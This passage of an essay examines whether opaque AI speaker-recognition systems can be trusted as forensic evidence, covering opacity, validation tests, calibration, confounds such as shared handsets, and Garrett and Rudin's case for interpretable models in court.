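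The two sides rely on different legal texts. *The opacity myth* notes that the English directions list testing, while Brown and colleagues rely on the reasoning in Slade. A laboratory that had excellent test results but could say nothing about the voices might meet the directions and still fail to satisfy a court that followed Slade.

### Understanding the method but not the result

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two things that experts may be unable to explain about a network: how the training data led to the particular numbers inside it (training opacity), and why a given input produced a given output (inference opacity).

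An engineer could list every calculation that turned the call about Pavel and Brno into a speaker embedding and still not know what in the man's voice raised the score. *From understanding to justifying*, three of whose four authors work at NFI, accepts that researchers cannot say what the individual parameters of such a model represent, or predict its output when the input changes slightly.

So the premise given to the interviewees is false about the method but largely true about individual results. *The opacity myth* anticipates this reply. It accepts that one could keep questioning developers until they ran out of answers, but considers that a philosophical debate with no practical relevance. However, not knowing the reasons for a result matters in practice if it can hide an error that the tests would miss.

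### Testing a system for one case

A good record in court can't replace a test, because a conviction doesn't prove that the expert was right. One judge whom Swofford and Champod interviewed recalled asking a firearms expert for his error rate. The expert said it was zero, because he had never testified in a case that ended without a conviction.

A voice laboratory can instead use recordings of known speakers that match the case, as NFI does. *From understanding to justifying* describes using some pairs of recordings to calibrate the system and others to validate it. Using separate pairs matters because a calibration model can look better on the pairs used to fit it than on new ones.

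The calibrated system produces a likelihood ratio for every validation pair. The laboratory summarises these ratios with Cllr and can also draw a Tippett plot, a graph with likelihood ratios along the bottom. For each value, one curve shows the share of different-speaker pairs with a ratio at least that high, and the other shows the share of same-speaker pairs with a ratio no higher. If the likelihood ratio in the case is 200, a reader can find 200 on the graph and see how often different-speaker pairs in the test produced a ratio at least that high.

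The plot also makes it possible to check calibration without any knowledge of the network. If likelihood ratios are well calibrated, at most 1 in 200 different-speaker pairs can get a value of 200 or more. This is because such values should be at least 200 times as common among same-speaker pairs, and they can't occur in more than 100% of those pairs. If the curve for a large test shows that 2% of different-speaker pairs get a value of 200 or more, the system overstates its strongest results, even if its Cllr is acceptable.

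The weak point of testing is the choice of recordings. *From understanding to justifying* warns that if the expert overlooks a relevant condition, the likelihood ratio and the test of the system are both wrong. The test would not reveal the error, because the calibration and validation recordings would still match each other.

### A good average can hide a misleading result

In an invented example, a laboratory tests its software on people speaking English over the telephone. Nine-tenths of the test pairs involve native English speakers, and one-tenth involve Czechs. Each different-speaker pair contains two people from the same group. To keep the arithmetic simple, the software gives only a "high" or a "low" score.

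| Test speakers | Same-speaker pairs scoring high | Different-speaker pairs scoring high | Likelihood ratio for a high score | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 10,000 | 100 | 0.28 |
| Native speakers | 810 of 900 | 18 of 9,000 | 450 | 0.25 |
| Czech speakers | 90 of 100 | 72 of 1,000 | 12.5 | 0.48 |

The laboratory calibrates the system on everyone together, so it reports a likelihood ratio of 100 for any high score and about 0.1 for any low one. The Cllr values in the table measure those reported ratios. The system is perfectly calibrated overall.

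But if both the suspect and the other possible callers are Czech, a high score supports a likelihood ratio of only 12.5. With prior odds of 1 to 20, the reported ratio of 100 gives a probability of 83% that the suspect made the call, while 12.5 gives 38%. Even the separate Cllr for Czech speakers might not alarm anyone, because 0.48 is well below 1, the value for a useless system. The laboratory has to compare the reported ratio with the results for that group.

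*The opacity myth* has a good answer to this example, because it asks for testing under the conditions of the case. A laboratory that followed this advice would use Czech speakers from the start and report 12.5, without knowing why the network confuses them. But someone still has to realise that accent matters and find the recordings. The bottom row has only a hundred same-speaker pairs, and there would be fewer if the expert also wanted men of a similar age calling from cars.

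The academics' worry that testing is impractical applies more to the supplier of a tool like Autocrime than to a laboratory preparing evidence. Five conditions with three variations each make 243 combinations, and testing each with 50 different speakers would take more than 12,000 people. The laboratory needs to test only the combination in its case, but the supplier has to worry about all of them because police may run the tool on any call they intercept.

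### Could this match be an exception?

Testing shows how often a system errs, but not whether it erred in a particular case. This uncertainty alone is no reason to reject a likelihood ratio, because the ratio of 100 in the example already reflects the 90 pairs of strangers who scored high. The possibility of error becomes a real objection when something about the case makes a false match more likely than it was in the test.

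Suppose the police took their known sample of the suspect's voice from an earlier call on the same handset as the questioned call. Training tends to make the network discard the sound of the equipment, but some may remain, and a shared handset could then raise the score. If every different-speaker pair in the test used two handsets, the test could not reveal this effect.

With an explanation that correctly pointed to the telephone, the laboratory would know what to test next. It could record different people on one handset, and same-speaker pairs under the same conditions. If 95% of the same-speaker pairs and 5% of the different-speaker pairs then scored high, the likelihood ratio would be 19 instead of 100. The explanation would have revealed the problem, but the laboratory would need the new test to calculate the corrected ratio.

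An unfaithful explanation could instead hide the telephone's influence. The sound of a telephone runs through the whole recording, so a heatmap might highlight the man's vowels and falsely reassure people that the network relied on his voice. A more direct check is to compare the call with a recording of the suspect on another telephone. If the score falls sharply, the handset may have contributed to the original score, though other differences between the recordings could also explain the drop.

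The laboratory can look for another kind of exception by comparing several known recordings of the suspect with each other. Low scores would suggest that the software handles his voice badly. High scores would be only partly reassuring, because they could not rule out a stranger who sounds very like him.

### When the accuracy has the wrong cause

*From understanding to justifying* describes a 2016 study in which Wu and Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and reported around 90% accuracy. The photographs of criminals came from police and the others came from the web, so the network may have learned to distinguish the two sources of photographs. An explanation method could have shown that the network relied on the curve of the nose or the distance between the eyes. Even with high accuracy and this explanation, there would still be no reason to believe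 that a face reveals criminality.

A voice test could go wrong in a similar way if the two recordings in every same-speaker pair came from the same session and those in every different-speaker pair came from different sessions. The software might then score well by matching the sound of the room rather than the speaker's voice.

The paper concludes that neither accuracy nor explanation is enough by itself. It proposes that people ask whether they are justified in believing a result, and gives three sorts of grounds:

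- **Technical grounds** include test results, suitable recordings and carefully built software.
- **Scientific grounds** are reasons to think the task is possible. Voices do carry information about identity, whereas nobody has shown that faces carry information about criminality.
- **Social grounds** include independent review, agreed standards, qualified practitioners and open debate among specialists.

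According to the paper, experts are likely to rely mostly on technical grounds, and judges and jurors mostly on social ones. The paper also concedes that a full explanation, where possible, would strengthen the justification, and that the right to a fair trial might require explainable methods anyway.

This is a sensible way to judge a system, but social grounds can mislead a court badly. One of the American judges criticised the Kentucky Supreme Court's decision in Johnson v. Commonwealth, which accepted microscopic hair comparison as good science largely because courts had admitted it for years without challenge. Courts also accepted voiceprinting for a long time. A judge who cannot follow the technical work should still ask for the two facts that *The opacity myth* considers essential, rather than rely on the method's reputation.

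### Should forensic models be readable from the start?

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that criminal courts should normally accept only models whose decisions people can trace step by step. The government would have to justify any exception. They do not accept that the choice is between an opaque model and an explanation added afterwards.

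They are as critical of post-hoc explanations as they are of unexplained results. They say such explanations can misrepresent what a model did and tend to be wrong in borderline cases, where people need them most. Even a wrong explanation can give an opaque system more authority.

Their examples of harm involve two separate problems. New York City's medical examiner used a DNA program whose code it refused to disclose. After a federal judge ordered disclosure, experts found serious flaws, and the office stopped using the program. The program was not too complex to understand, so disclosing the code was enough to expose its flaws. In Broward County, Florida, officials assessing defendants before trial apparently spent years using a score designed for parole, although the risk assessment program, COMPAS, also had one designed for pretrial use. A formula that officials could read might have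 made the mistake easier to spot.

Garrett and Rudin's larger claim is that courts can get readable models without giving up accuracy. They have good evidence for this in predicting reoffending. They cite research in which two pieces of information predicted it as accurately as COMPAS, which can use up to 137. They also reproduce a New Mexico checklist that anyone could fill in by hand, with two points for being 22 or younger and three for a pending charge. For images, they describe networks that identify a bird by showing which part of its wing or crest resembles a stored example.

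Voice is largely absent from this argument. *The Right to a Glass Box* has sections on risk assessment, facial recognition, predictive policing, linking crimes into a series and forensic evidence, but none on speaker recognition. The abstract of *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (Garrett and Rudin, 2023) names DNA mixtures, facial recognition and the risk of reoffending. DNA is a poor guide to voice, because statisticians can already say what every parameter in the usual DNA models represents. *When algorithms testify* argues that courts should admit AI-assisted DNA analysis, but this difference limits how far that conclusion can be extended to voice.

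The results for reoffending might not carry over to speaker recognition. *Psychological AI* cites a review of 97 forecasting studies in which complex methods had 27% more error on average than simple ones. It suggests that simple methods can predict better when a problem is poorly defined and the world keeps changing. Comparing two voices, by contrast, has a definite answer, people's vocal tracts change slowly, and engineers can train a network on a million recordings. But recording conditions vary a great deal, so a simpler system might work better on an unfamiliar telephone line, though someone would have to test that.

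In tests so far, transparent speaker recognition systems have been less accurate than ordinary ones. PhiNet and BA-LR, which display part of the calculation itself, made clearly more errors than ordinary systems on celebrity recordings. BA-LR came closer on intercepted calls, which is a good reason to keep developing such designs. But these results don't support the claim in Garrett and Rudin's *Letter to White House* that "nothing will be lost" by requiring transparency, if that means banning opaque speaker recognition.

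Others who dislike black boxes have been more cautious. *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, quotes an admission that simple models have yet to match black boxes in some areas. Babic and Cohen (2023) call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design", but still see real performance trade-offs in switching to interpretable models. Rudin was still making her argument in an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity, and why we don't need black boxes*.

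Garrett and Rudin propose a legal rule that is more flexible than the letter, a presumption in favour of a readable model unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. A laboratory could try to supply that evidence by running an opaque system and a readable one on the same recordings under the conditions of the case. If the opaque system had a Cllr of 0.2 and the readable one 0.6, insisting on the readable one would deprive the court of much better evidence, including evidence that might clear a suspect. If the values were 0.20 and 0.22, being able to inspect the calculation could easily matter more than the small loss in performance.

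Either system would still need the test, because a readable calculation can also give misleading likelihood ratios, as BA-LR's did before calibration.

### Testing a tool that only produces leads

Some courts have cared less about reliability when a result only guides an investigation. In Geiger v. State (2017), a Maryland appeal court said the reliability of a computerised identification did not matter, because the identification was not evidence and only put the investigator on the right track.

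Garrett and Rudin disagree, arguing that investigative systems need validation too because coming under investigation is itself a serious matter. They compare such a system to a secret informant. If the FBI paid millions of dollars to informants whose tips led to arrests, the public would want to know whether the tips were any good, even if no informant ever testified.

A police force cannot prepare a separate test for every intercepted call, but it can test the tool on a varied sample, including recordings from old cases in which other evidence has established who was speaking. The force should report false and missed matches separately for each language, type of line and group of speakers, since one overall figure could hide the sort of problem in the Czech example. In old cases, investigators may have settled the speaker's identity most often where the recording was clear or the match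 was right, so the force should also record every lead that officers check and drop, with the reason. Otherwise its figures could leave out the false matches that took up the most time.
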